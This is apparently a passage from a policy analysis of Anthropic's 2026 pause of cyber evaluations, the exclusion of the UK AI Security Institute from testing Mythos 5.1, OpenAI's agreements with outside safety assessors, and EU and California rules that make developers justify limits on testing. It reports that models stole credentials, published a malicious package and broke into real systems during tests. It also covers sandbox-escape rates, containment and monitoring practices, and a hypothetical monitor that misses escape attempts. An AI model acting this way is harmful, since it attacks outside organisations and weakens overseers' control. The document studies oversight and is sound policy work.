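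Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from one company and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded the target was real. All three models ran without their usual classifiers, as is standard in such tests.

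Anthropic's two accounts of the halt differ slightly. On 30 July it wrote that it had stopped "all cyber evaluations" on 23 July. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, described a pause in external cyber evaluations of pre-release models and a brief pause in internal ones. Probably all the evaluations stopped on 23 July and the internal ones restarted first. Anthropic did not give a date for either restart. Reuters reported that the external pause lasted "several weeks", but Anthropic's post uses that phrase only for its pause in training. Outside testing had resumed by 31 August, so it was halted for at most 39 days.

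| Activity | What Anthropic did | Position on 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| Outside cyber tests of unreleased models | Stopped them | Resumed, with new conditions for testers |
| Its own cyber tests | Stopped them briefly | Resumed, with new monitoring |
| Higher-risk training exercises for unreleased models | Paused them for several weeks | Mostly resumed, with some still paused |
| Partners' use of Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards | Mentioned no pause | Preparing similar conditions |
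| Customers' use of models with safeguards | Mentioned no pause | Exempt from the conditions |

Neither post mentions a halt to outside tests on other subjects, such as biology or deception.

Anthropic asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. By default, the test must run in a sealed environment whose only outside connection is to the model. Before starting, the tester should have the model try to escape from that environment under close human supervision. The tester should also confirm that the task can be solved, because a model given an impossible task tends to look for a way around it. Every prompt should state what the model may attack. A monitor should watch each run live and end it if the model goes outside the permitted scope. Anthropic said it follows the same practices.

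### Whether security explains the halt

The security explanation does well on most of the tests for a pretext. Anthropic named a specific danger that had already harmed real organisations. It limited the halt to the kind of test that had caused the harm, and its conditions for resuming address that danger. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic also paused in-house testing and part of its training. The training pause presumably delayed its next models, which a company would hardly accept just to keep evaluators out.

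Anthropic stopped the tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, a week before the public heard of them, so it was not responding to criticism of these incidents.

Outsiders apparently waited longer than Anthropic's own staff. This may not have been unequal treatment, because the breaches had happened in an outside firm's environment and Anthropic can fix its own systems faster than it can get commitments from other organisations. It had a second reason for caution after 4 August, when UK AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given the model a connection. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI models had attacked real people and organisations during the institute's tests.

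Anthropic's treatment of the partners who used Mythos 5 is harder to explain. They too had a model without cyber safeguards, and on 31 August Anthropic was still developing conditions for them. Anthropic would probably answer that evaluations are unusually likely to produce this behaviour because they reward persistence and run thousands of times. That is a fair distinction, but a partner using Mythos 5 to search for software flaws also wants it to be persistent.

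The new conditions could limit testing. Anthropic wants testers to spend considerable time on escape attempts before testing begins, which would take up most of a test as short as the three days UK AISI had with Claude Opus 4.6. A small nonprofit may also struggle to pay for live monitoring of thousands of runs.

### Room for reputational and legal motives

Another breach could also have brought lawsuits and bad publicity while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so its lawyers and communications staff would have wanted the tests stopped too. But Anthropic very likely would have stopped them anyway, because its models were breaking into strangers' computers and it did not yet know how often.

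Commercial motives had more room to influence what Anthropic told the public. On 30 July the company called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the test setup was more to blame than the model. That explanation was more convenient for a company that sells the model, but Anthropic withdrew it in a later assessment. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, but when researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, it still took offensive actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In the later assessment, Anthropic blamed biased reasoning and recklessness in its models, and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed.

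Anthropic's first account may have been hasty rather than self-serving. The company said it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, and its first search missed a fourth incident, from January. It found that one in August while collecting transcripts for METR, then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. A company concerned mainly with its image would have had little reason to publish such an unflattering correction.

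Anthropic was less forthcoming with Congress. Casar (2026), a member of the House of Representatives, wrote on 2 September that the company had not released the logs he had requested or fully answered most of his questions. One question was whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unusual activity before 23 July. If someone had, saying so could hurt Anthropic in court, so a legal motive for silence is plausible. Anthropic had said it was withholding most transcripts for a different reason, to protect the organisations its models had attacked, though it later published the Mythos 5 transcript. Casar's first letter was dated 10 August, too late to have prompted the halt, but it may have affected how fully Anthropic explained the halt.

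Anthropic also signed an agreement for METR to investigate the incidents. The agreement gave METR eight weeks, with an option to extend, and access to transcripts from outside the incident period. Employees may share confidential information with METR. These terms make it less likely that Anthropic halted testing to avoid outside scrutiny.

### The export restrictions of June

The exclusion of UK AISI followed a summer in which the American government repeatedly intervened in who could use new models. In June it imposed export restrictions on Mythos 5 and its sister model Fable 5 after officials learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. According to Minval's Russian summary of a later Financial Times report, the restrictions barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those employed by American AI companies. Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone.

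Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*, Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the government had acted "reluctantly" after Anthropic put its consumer product ahead of safety. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in three phone calls with officials that the jailbreak did not let people use the model without its guardrails.

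The government restored access in stages, starting with Americans. *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (South China Morning Post, 2026) reported on 27 June that Anthropic could supply Mythos to some "trusted" American firms, and *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (Moon, 2026) described selected organisations regaining access. *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review* (Ticong, 2026) reported that the White House had cleared both models by 1 July. Anthropic had tightened its safeguards and offered the government more early access to end the restrictions.

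According to a source cited in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), two White House offices also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to partners the government approved. The Information reported that one of them, the Office of the National Cyber Director, had earlier briefed developers on a planned system of voluntary government reviews. President Trump signed an order that month asking companies to submit advanced models 30 days before release, but KEYT reported that the submission process did not yet exist and that companies were unsure which agency was in charge.

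In July CNBC reported that the government would also have to approve the lists of partners who received the companies' cyber models. A White House official denied that it approved releases and called participation "voluntary", according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. Both accounts could be accurate, because a company that has just lost two products for weeks may treat a voluntary process as compulsory.

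### How the evidence on Mythos 5.1 changed

Anthropic had worked with UK AISI for some time, and in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* it credited the two institutes with having "materially improved the security of our systems". Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the release of Mythos 5.1 was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the British institute. Mythos has fewer safeguards and is for approved organisations. Anthropic sells the same underlying model to everyone as Fable, with strong protections against misuse.

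The explanations for the exclusion became more or less likely as new facts appeared.

| Date in 2026 | New fact | More likely | Less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic limits Mythos 5.1 to American organisations and says it is coordinating wider access with the US government | Government direction | Worry about how well particular testers contain the model |
| Early September | UK AISI tests OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release | A reason specific to Anthropic | A complete American ban on British testing |
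| By 9 September | British officials say they suspect an American request, and Anthropic declines to comment | Government direction, slightly | None |
| Later in September | UK AISI's director tells Parliament that nobody outside the US has the model | Any reason that separates testers by country | A wish to avoid UK AISI in particular |
| Late September | Politico reports a White House request | Government direction, strongly | A purely commercial decision |
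| 12 October | Britain announces access to the latest models after Washington changes its position | Government direction | A lasting objection by Anthropic |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.2, which UK AISI had tested | Government direction, slightly | A lasting objection by Anthropic |

The launch announcement was the first sign of American involvement. A developer worried about containment would choose testers by the quality of their precautions, whatever their country. One worried about trade secrets would exclude people with ties to its competitors, many of whom are American. Anthropic instead distinguished between American and foreign testers, as the government had done in June.

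Another possible explanation for the exclusion is that Anthropic no longer trusted UK AISI with such a model after the institute's mishap with Mythos 5 the month before. But Anthropic had resumed outside cyber tests by the day before the launch, under conditions it could have asked UK AISI to meet. It could also have offered the institute tests that needed no internet connection. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says that similar American organisations did get the model, so a shortage of time after the July halt doesn't explain the exclusion very well either.

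The comparison with Astra initially seemed to be evidence against the US government having directed UK AISI's exclusion. OpenAI had placed Astra at its highest level of cyber danger, but UK AISI still tested it before its release in the same week. If Washington had banned all early British testing, OpenAI had ignored the ban. But Washington may only have wanted to test the models first. It could have finished with Astra, but not with Mythos 5.1, early enough for UK AISI to test the model before release. The White House may also have made its request to Anthropic before making one to OpenAI.

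The Financial Times report added more suspicion than evidence. According to Minval's account of it, a British government source said national security officials feared the start of a trend. Some officials thought Anthropic might have acted at Washington's request, but nobody had confirmed this. They presumably knew about the June restrictions and had read Anthropic's announcement, so they may have based their suspicion on public information. ITPro reported their broader fear of a "protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

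Anthropic's refusal to comment is weak evidence for any explanation, since developers often stay silent whatever their motive. Its silence towards the institute is slightly stronger evidence. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg report, says Anthropic gave UK AISI no explanation. The two were in daily contact, so Anthropic could have explained an ordinary commercial or technical reason in private.

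In a September letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access" (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Byrne (2026) had written to him on 7 September to arrange a meeting, without mentioning Mythos. De Zoete gave no reason for the limit there, but Anthropic was probably not avoiding UK AISI as a critic, since it had left out every other foreign organisation too. De Zoete had an interest in playing down the loss, but Anthropic could easily have contradicted him if he had misreported its position.

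### Whether Washington's request covered Mythos 5.1

In late September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with UK AISI until the American government had tested them. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. Because the official spoke for the administration that made the request, the report is much better evidence than the earlier suspicions in London. A British official then confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

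None of this documents a request about Mythos 5.1. ITPro linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which the two companies launched on 22 September. Mint, summarising Politico, wrote only that Anthropic "appears to have followed the request so far", and gave Mythos 5.1 as the example. Anthropic declined to comment on Politico's report.

Later coverage reported this inference as fact. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* stated that the American request had led Anthropic to keep Mythos 5.1 from British officials. The Russian newspaper Kommersant dated the request to late September and also called it the cause of the exclusion. But Anthropic had released the model on 1 September, so a request made in late September came at least three weeks too late to have caused the exclusion.

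The best evidence of an earlier request is the official's remark that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". Taken literally, that includes Mythos 5.1. But officials sometimes describe a new practice as an old one, and the remark doesn't show when anyone told Anthropic. CNBC's report suggests that the company may instead have been following an understanding from the summer about which partners could have its cyber models. Some kind of government direction is the most likely explanation for the exclusion, but the evidence doesn't establish that the specific request Politico described was the cause.

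Events in the autumn strengthened the case for government direction. On 12 October, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) relayed a report that the Trump administration had withdrawn its request. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced the same day that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) also reported his assurance. Narayan didn't list every model, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, and ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access.

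Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November. UK AISI, METR and Frontier Design had tested the underlying model before release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). So UK AISI was testing a new Mythos model within weeks of the American reversal, as one would expect if the government had caused the exclusion.

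Mythos 5.2 was also less likely to reach outside a test enclosure that had been deliberately weakened. It used outside credentials or files in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 21 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 percent for Mythos 5. The lower rate might have made a developer worried about containment more willing to share Mythos 5.2, although UK AISI had been allowed to test Mythos 5, which had the highest rate of the three.

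### Why Anthropic might have complied

If the White House did ask, Anthropic still had to decide whether to agree. The Greek news site Enikos, relaying Politico's account, described a choice between withholding models from a well-resourced testing body and displeasing the White House. Displeasing it could lead to another sudden ban like the one in June, which would have alarmed investors just as Anthropic was about to sell shares at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. The company's relations with parts of the administration had also only recently improved after the Defense Department designated it a supply-chain risk.

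Anthropic would have had these commercial and legal reasons to comply even if it thought the request pointless. It may equally have agreed that American agencies should see a powerful hacking model first. Its later conduct doesn't show which motive it had, because a company with either one would have restored UK AISI's access once Washington dropped its objection.

Anthropic never publicly gave a security reason for excluding UK AISI, so whatever its motive, it did not use security as a pretext. The fairer criticism is that it did not explain the exclusion to the public or, apparently, to the institute.

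### Why the White House might have asked

The White House gave its reasons through the senior official, who told Politico that the government wanted to review the models and make sure American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners. A model that finds software flaws can help defenders repair them, and defenders benefit from having it before anyone else. Britain has also used frontier AI for defence. Narayan said two government pilots had identified more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities.

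But this reason doesn't explain the limit well. Anthropic was already supplying Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations, and it isn't obvious why a testing institute run by a close ally would endanger American systems more than those organisations would. UK AISI's August incident would have been a more specific ground for concern, but none of the officials quoted in these reports mentioned it, and it would have called for a sealed test environment rather than an American review.

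The official's other reason, that "they're American companies", is a claim about who should come first, not about any danger. British officials feared protectionism, but UK AISI doesn't compete with American companies, and keeping a model from its testers would do little for American industry. Sacks, who had defended the restrictions on Anthropic, warned in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that limiting access to advanced models could undermine Trump's strategy for winning the AI race. A White House pursuing industrial policy would have had reason to heed that warning.

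A wish in Washington to control reviews of American models fits better. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported British fears that only Washington would conduct such reviews. Trump had also dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", while Britain wanted UK AISI to have a leading role in international testing. A US government that shared Trump's view might want to see each model first and not want a foreign institute to publish findings before it did.

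The reversal gives some support to this reading. Bloomberg and the Telegraph credited British lobbying, and neither country announced that American systems had become safer in the meantime. If agencies needed time to repair flaws before each model went abroad, they would also need it for the next model. However, the two governments may have agreed on precautions in private, and a government can drop a sincere security demand to please an ally. The text of the original request would be better evidence than another anonymous quotation. Its date would show whether it came before 1 September, and its wording might show whether it covered every foreign tester or only British ones.

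## Contracts and laws that require developers to give reasons

No known contract or law required Anthropic to tell UK AISI or the public why it left the institute out of the tests of Mythos 5.1. A few contracts and laws now limit the reasons a developer may act on or require it to state them. These include OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with its embedded assessors, the EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53. An EU rule for social media platforms and search engines goes further than any of these on one point.

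### What a duty to explain changes

When developers have no duty to explain a limit on testing, silence is weak evidence of a hidden motive, because most innocent developers also say nothing. In the earlier example with invented numbers, silence raised the probability of a hidden motive only from 50 percent to about 51. Silence would be stronger evidence if a law required every developer to give a reason. Suppose that under such a law, 10 percent of innocent developers still gave no reason, through carelessness, and half of those with a hidden motive stayed silent and risked the penalty. Silence would then raise the probability from 50 percent to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.05), or about 83 percent.

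A duty to give reasons is much more useful when someone outside the company can check them, because some developers with something to hide will comply by making up a reason. Suppose half of them do, and 100 developers are split evenly between those with something to hide and those without. If 45 developers give a true reason and 25 a false one, a reader who believes them all will be wrong more than a third of the time. If an outsider can examine what each company withheld and exposes four in five of the false reasons, only five of the remaining fifty reasons are false.

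A written reason also records how the developer explained its decision at the time. If a company writes in November that a document would help thieves and in January that it would help competitors, anyone can compare the two statements. This works only if the wording is specific, because a reason like "confidentiality" is consistent with almost any facts that emerge later, as the Air Force's claim was in *Reynolds*.

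METR's reports show that when an evaluator regularly discloses redactions, readers can learn something from the absence of a disclosure. In its report on four developers, METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. In a later report on how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, METR said that "some of the key findings that most informed our conclusions about risk were redacted." METR evidently does report important redactions, which makes its earlier assurance more believable.

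But the notice doesn't give Anthropic's reason. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks that might stop the research from getting still faster. That analysis would interest a competitor. Anthropic might also think it dangerous to help anyone else speed up, which would be closer to a security reason.

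### What OpenAI agreed with its four assessors

Apollo and Transluce have both described their terms in some detail.

| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone could detect it | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough |
| Length | Four months | Six weeks, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |
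| Grounds for refusing information | Technical infeasibility, security risks or protection of intellectual property | None specified; OpenAI decides on each request |
| What OpenAI may cut from the report | Confidential information, but not simply because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the assessor may disclose about limits | Its working conditions, questions it could not assess and the effect of redactions | Every request for more access, OpenAI's answer and the effect on its conclusions |

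Apollo's terms come closer to regulating motive. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI agreed not to withhold data merely because it could be unfavourable to the company. OpenAI made a similar promise about redactions. These promises bar it from limiting what Apollo sees or publishes purely to protect its reputation, but still allow limits for security, commercial or practical reasons.

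The word "simply" weakens the promise about redactions. A test result can be both embarrassing and confidential, and a request to remove it would then not rest simply on its being unfavourable. To enforce the promise, Apollo would have to show that OpenAI would have left in the same kind of information if the result had been good, perhaps by finding a favourable result of the same kind that OpenAI had let through. The published descriptions also include no requirement that OpenAI say which of the three grounds it is using when it refuses information.

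Transluce's terms don't list permitted grounds for refusal, but readers could learn more about motive from them over time, because Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. If OpenAI granted every request for sensitive technical material but declined every request about how it decides to release a model, readers could learn a good deal about OpenAI's motives even if it never explained a refusal. Six weeks may be too short for much of a pattern to appear.

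Transluce can also take a disagreement about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings, so someone other than OpenAI's management will see what management removed. But the committee is still part of OpenAI's governance, and Transluce's announcement includes no requirement that the committee tell the public whether a redaction was justified.

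Transluce may test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models. Because the ban applies whatever Transluce finds, it isn't a reaction to an unwelcome finding. It could protect an unannounced product or keep attackers from learning about a model's weaknesses, but Transluce's announcement doesn't give OpenAI's reason. Internal models matter a great deal for safety because a company's staff may use them for months before any release.

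METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. In the announcement that thezvi quotes, OpenAI says METR will set its own priorities within that run and can question checkpoints and read the records of training, tests and monitoring. OpenAI and METR have preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on its scope. Mother Jones complained that the "agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements" for METR's work were undefined. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI refused METR something or METR never negotiated for it.

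Goodfire will analyse models' internals during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some of what it learns. thezvi thought this looked much like contract work, and relayed a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's access may be very deep, but because it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, it has less occasion than an auditor to ask why OpenAI won't show it something, or to tell the public about the refusal.

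In June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's whole post on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has since given up some control. Apollo may reach its own conclusions and Transluce has editorial control, although OpenAI can still remove evidence from both organizations' reports.

### The September pledge and the evaluators' own standards

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman pledged "employee-like access", but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. thezvi added that none of the assessments would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

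The lack of Slack access makes it harder to judge motive as well as safety. An assessor who finds that a record is missing could search Slack for discussion of whether to provide it. Slack also contains salaries, legal advice and product plans, so OpenAI would have sound reasons to refuse unrestricted access. It would have weaker reasons to refuse a search limited to channels about safety, and the word "employee" in the pledge would mean little unless the pledge covered at least something like that.

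In October, METR had published its own proposal for a broad survey of how models misbehave, including internal incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones quotes METR's view that outside researchers would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, including the training code and the company's simulation tools. OpenAI's announcement lists source code among the resources that assessors may receive, so the two documents describe fairly similar kinds of access. They differ much more in breadth, because METR's first assessment covers a single training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was "less expansive" than METR's proposal. The passages that Mother Jones and thezvi quote give no reason for the difference.

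The evaluators' public letter of September listed independent control of findings among its minimum conditions. The terms for Apollo and Transluce largely meet that condition if "findings" means only conclusions, but fall short if it also includes the evidence for them. Readers who are told that a model behaved badly, but not how often or in what circumstances, have to take the evaluator's word for it. The terms are still better than the strict editorial control that, according to Reuters' sources, OpenAI sought in October.

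Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims and report the result publicly. It called its principles a minimal starting point and warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave their findings little weight. According to EconoTimes, Apollo had already said that the OpenAI pilot did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo signed anyway, presumably because it expected to learn something and to win better terms later.

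An assessment built around specific claims has an advantage when the developer withholds information. If OpenAI claims that its training did not encourage models to work against the company, but refuses to share the records that would show this, Apollo can report that the claim is unverified without knowing why OpenAI refused.

### OpenAI's defence and the critics' case

In a passage that thezvi quotes, OpenAI says the assessors helped shape its procedures, meant to reconcile deep access with "security, confidentiality, oversight" and independent work. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the access covered some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

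OpenAI also argues that embedded assessments have no standards yet, which is a fair reason to start with a pilot. The company let four capable organisations in at once when no law required it, though ITPro noted that OpenAI was under political pressure. But "security, confidentiality, oversight" covers nearly every motive a developer could have, so the phrase doesn't explain any particular limit.

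Anthropic's agreement with METR makes the general security argument harder to accept. Anthropic also has to protect its weights and worry about rivals, yet in October it gave six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk assessment staff. OpenAI could answer that it was admitting four organisations rather than one, or that its systems are harder to divide safely, but it would need to state that reason.

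The critics disagree about how bad the terms are. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate whom thezvi quoted, called METR's arrangement "extremely narrow" but thought all four collaborations were reasonable as a first step. Mother Jones argued that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI have the final say on much of what it covered, or dictate different terms to each assessor. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. Different terms are less suspicious than it suggests, since a team that studies training records needs different access from one that reviews tests. But the critics' central point, that these terms do not deliver what Altman promised, is correct.

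### Withholding a document or narrowing the scope

Within three weeks of the announcement, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the initial access OpenAI had intended to give. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Chen also said OpenAI was "disappointed at this attempt to influence decision making" while talks continued.

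Chen said the assessors had access to the company's largest training run so far, its transcripts and monitors, and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's reporting, adds that the disputed stage was reinforcement learning. It also reports that neither side named a specific request that OpenAI had refused, and that OpenAI did not say which part of Meinke's statement was inaccurate.

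The two accounts may differ less than they seem to. Apollo plans one report on whether training encouraged subversion and another on tests, internal use and detection. If Chen was describing only the access for the first report, "initial" could be accurate, and Meinke would be wrong about the full scope. But OpenAI had promised "selected public and unreleased models" for that first stage, and one run of one model is less than that. Chen's description also closely resembles the scope OpenAI had announced for METR, so perhaps OpenAI had prepared one set of records and offered it to both METR and Apollo. That would be a practical reason for the limit, though OpenAI hasn't given it.

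The dispute also exposes a gap in Apollo's terms. UA.News reports that they limit access to agreed claims, specific models and set periods. The three grounds for withholding, and the promise not to hide unfavourable data, apply only to information within those limits. If OpenAI reads the scope narrowly, it can leave most of its records outside the assessment without needing a permitted ground, because the contract would not count this as withholding. That would explain why the two sides could argue so sharply without pointing to a refused request.

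Because Apollo had the right to explain its working conditions, the public learned of the problem months before any report was due. When Apollo used that right, OpenAI accused it of trying to apply pressure. Nightingale concluded in a memo that the access was "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment", and predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could reach no conclusion. Chen's account will be easy to check by the time the report is due, because "initial" was an honest description if OpenAI has widened the access by then.

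### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, requires developers to give a justification if they use no outside evaluator. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the voluntary Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains this requirement, and Meta refused to sign.

Under that chapter, qualified independent evaluators should test any model capable enough to pose what the EU's AI Act calls systemic risk. A developer is exempt if it shows either that the model is at least as safe as another model whose risks it has already assessed, or that it searched early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. A signatory that relies on either exemption has to explain in its report on the model how it met the conditions.

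Neither exception mentions theft, misuse or trade secrets, so a signatory can't justify a complete lack of outside testing by saying that testing would be a security risk. Security is instead a condition for choosing evaluators, who must have suitable information security and agree to protect commercial secrets. A reluctant developer could reject one evaluator after another as insecure, but it would then have to claim that it found nobody suitable, and the rejected evaluators could contradict it.

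The Code requires much less of developers that allow outside testing but limit it. They should give outside evaluators adequate access, information and time, and describe in their reports what the evaluators received, but they don't have to explain why a tester had three days instead of 20. Of the eleven releases counted earlier, only gpt-oss went without independent tests, so the duty to justify having none would have produced an explanation in one case at most.

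The developer gives its reason to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The office receives the report without redactions, unless a national security law that binds the developer requires them. An American government order could therefore keep information from the European regulator too. The public gets at most a summary, from which the developer may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards.

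Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act or giving misleading information in answer to a formal request. The grounds for fines do not explicitly include a false justification in a report under the Code. To fine a developer that gave one, the Commission would probably have to formally request the reason and receive the same false answer, or prove that the missing evaluation itself breached the Act.

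### SB 53 on redactions

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators took part. A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must then describe the nature of the redaction and the justification for it, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

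The statute lists trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety as separate grounds for redaction, so a developer that writes an honest justification should have to say which of them apply. But it has to describe its justification only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". A developer could reasonably argue that explaining a security redaction would reveal the weakness. A less scrupulous developer could use the same words to excuse a justification of half a line.

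The duty to keep the unredacted original for five years may prove more useful than the duty to explain the redactions. Judith Loether found the *Reynolds* accident report about half a century after the crash, when hardly anyone could say what the officials had been thinking. Within five years, an investigator can still question the employee who made the redaction. But the Act doesn't require developers to send the unredacted text to anyone automatically, so the state's attorney general has to suspect something and demand it.

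The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. A court would have to decide whether a false reason for a redaction counts as a statement about managing catastrophic risk. For a company of OpenAI's size, the embarrassment of losing such a case would matter more than the money.

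SB 53's redaction rule covers only what a developer publishes to comply with the Act. It doesn't apply to the cuts OpenAI may request in Apollo's reports, because Apollo publishes them. A developer that tells the public an evaluator had one week has reported the extent of the evaluator's involvement, and has no duty to explain why the time was so short.

### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

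The EU's Digital Services Act deals with a similar conflict between researchers and very large online platforms and search engines. Under Article 40, researchers who study risks to society can ask a national regulator to approve them. Once it approves them, the regulator sends the platform or search engine a reasoned request for the data they need.

The platform has 15 days to object. It may do so only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data, or that access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or in the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also propose another means of access, or other data, that would be sufficient for the research. The regulator then has 15 days to decide.

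Article 40 turns the test of safer alternatives into a legal duty. When Facebook told the New York University researchers that their browser extension endangered privacy, the American regulator could only hope that this was not a pretext. A platform that raised such a concern under Article 40 would have to suggest a safer way to study the same thing, and someone else would judge whether it was good enough. A company that wants no scrutiny gains much less from inventing a security concern if researchers are usually given access in a secure room instead of being refused.

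Article 40 is less helpful for establishing which motive the platform had, though the motive matters little to a researcher who receives the data. Security and trade secrets appear in the same clause, and a secure room can address both concerns. Commercial interests are the weaker ground under the Act's preamble, which states that they should not lead to a refusal of data the research needs.

The penalties are heavier than California's, at up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover for breaking the rules and up to 1 percent for misleading information. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Act, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. A different part of Article 40 covers that access, so the fine shows that the Commission will act for researchers but not how well the duty to propose alternatives works. The article also doesn't give anyone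 a right to test a frontier model before release.

| | Who can check the reason | Are security and commercial grounds separate? | If the reason is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's terms | Apollo, for material it has seen | Yes, but no published duty to name one | Apollo can report the effect on its conclusions |
| EU Code | The AI Office | Neither excuses a lack of outside evaluators | A fine is possible, probably after a formal request |
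| SB 53 | The attorney general, after demanding the original | Yes, as far as the developer can explain them safely | A penalty of up to $1 million, if a court applies the rule on false statements |
| Article 40 | The national regulator | No | The regulator can reject the objection, and fines are possible |

### One withheld document under two sets of rules

Suppose OpenAI has an internal document about the monitor that watches its models for attempts to escape control. The document explains how the monitor works, lists the kinds of behaviour it misses, and records that it missed 30 percent of staged attempts. (The document and the figure are invented.) The design would interest competitors, the list would help anyone trying to get past the monitor, and the 30 percent figure would embarrass OpenAI if it were published.

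Apollo asks for the document because one of Apollo's questions is whether anyone could detect a model's reasoning about subversion. OpenAI might answer that the document concerns a model or period outside the agreed scope. Apollo could tell the public that OpenAI gave this answer, but OpenAI would not need any of the three permitted grounds to give it.

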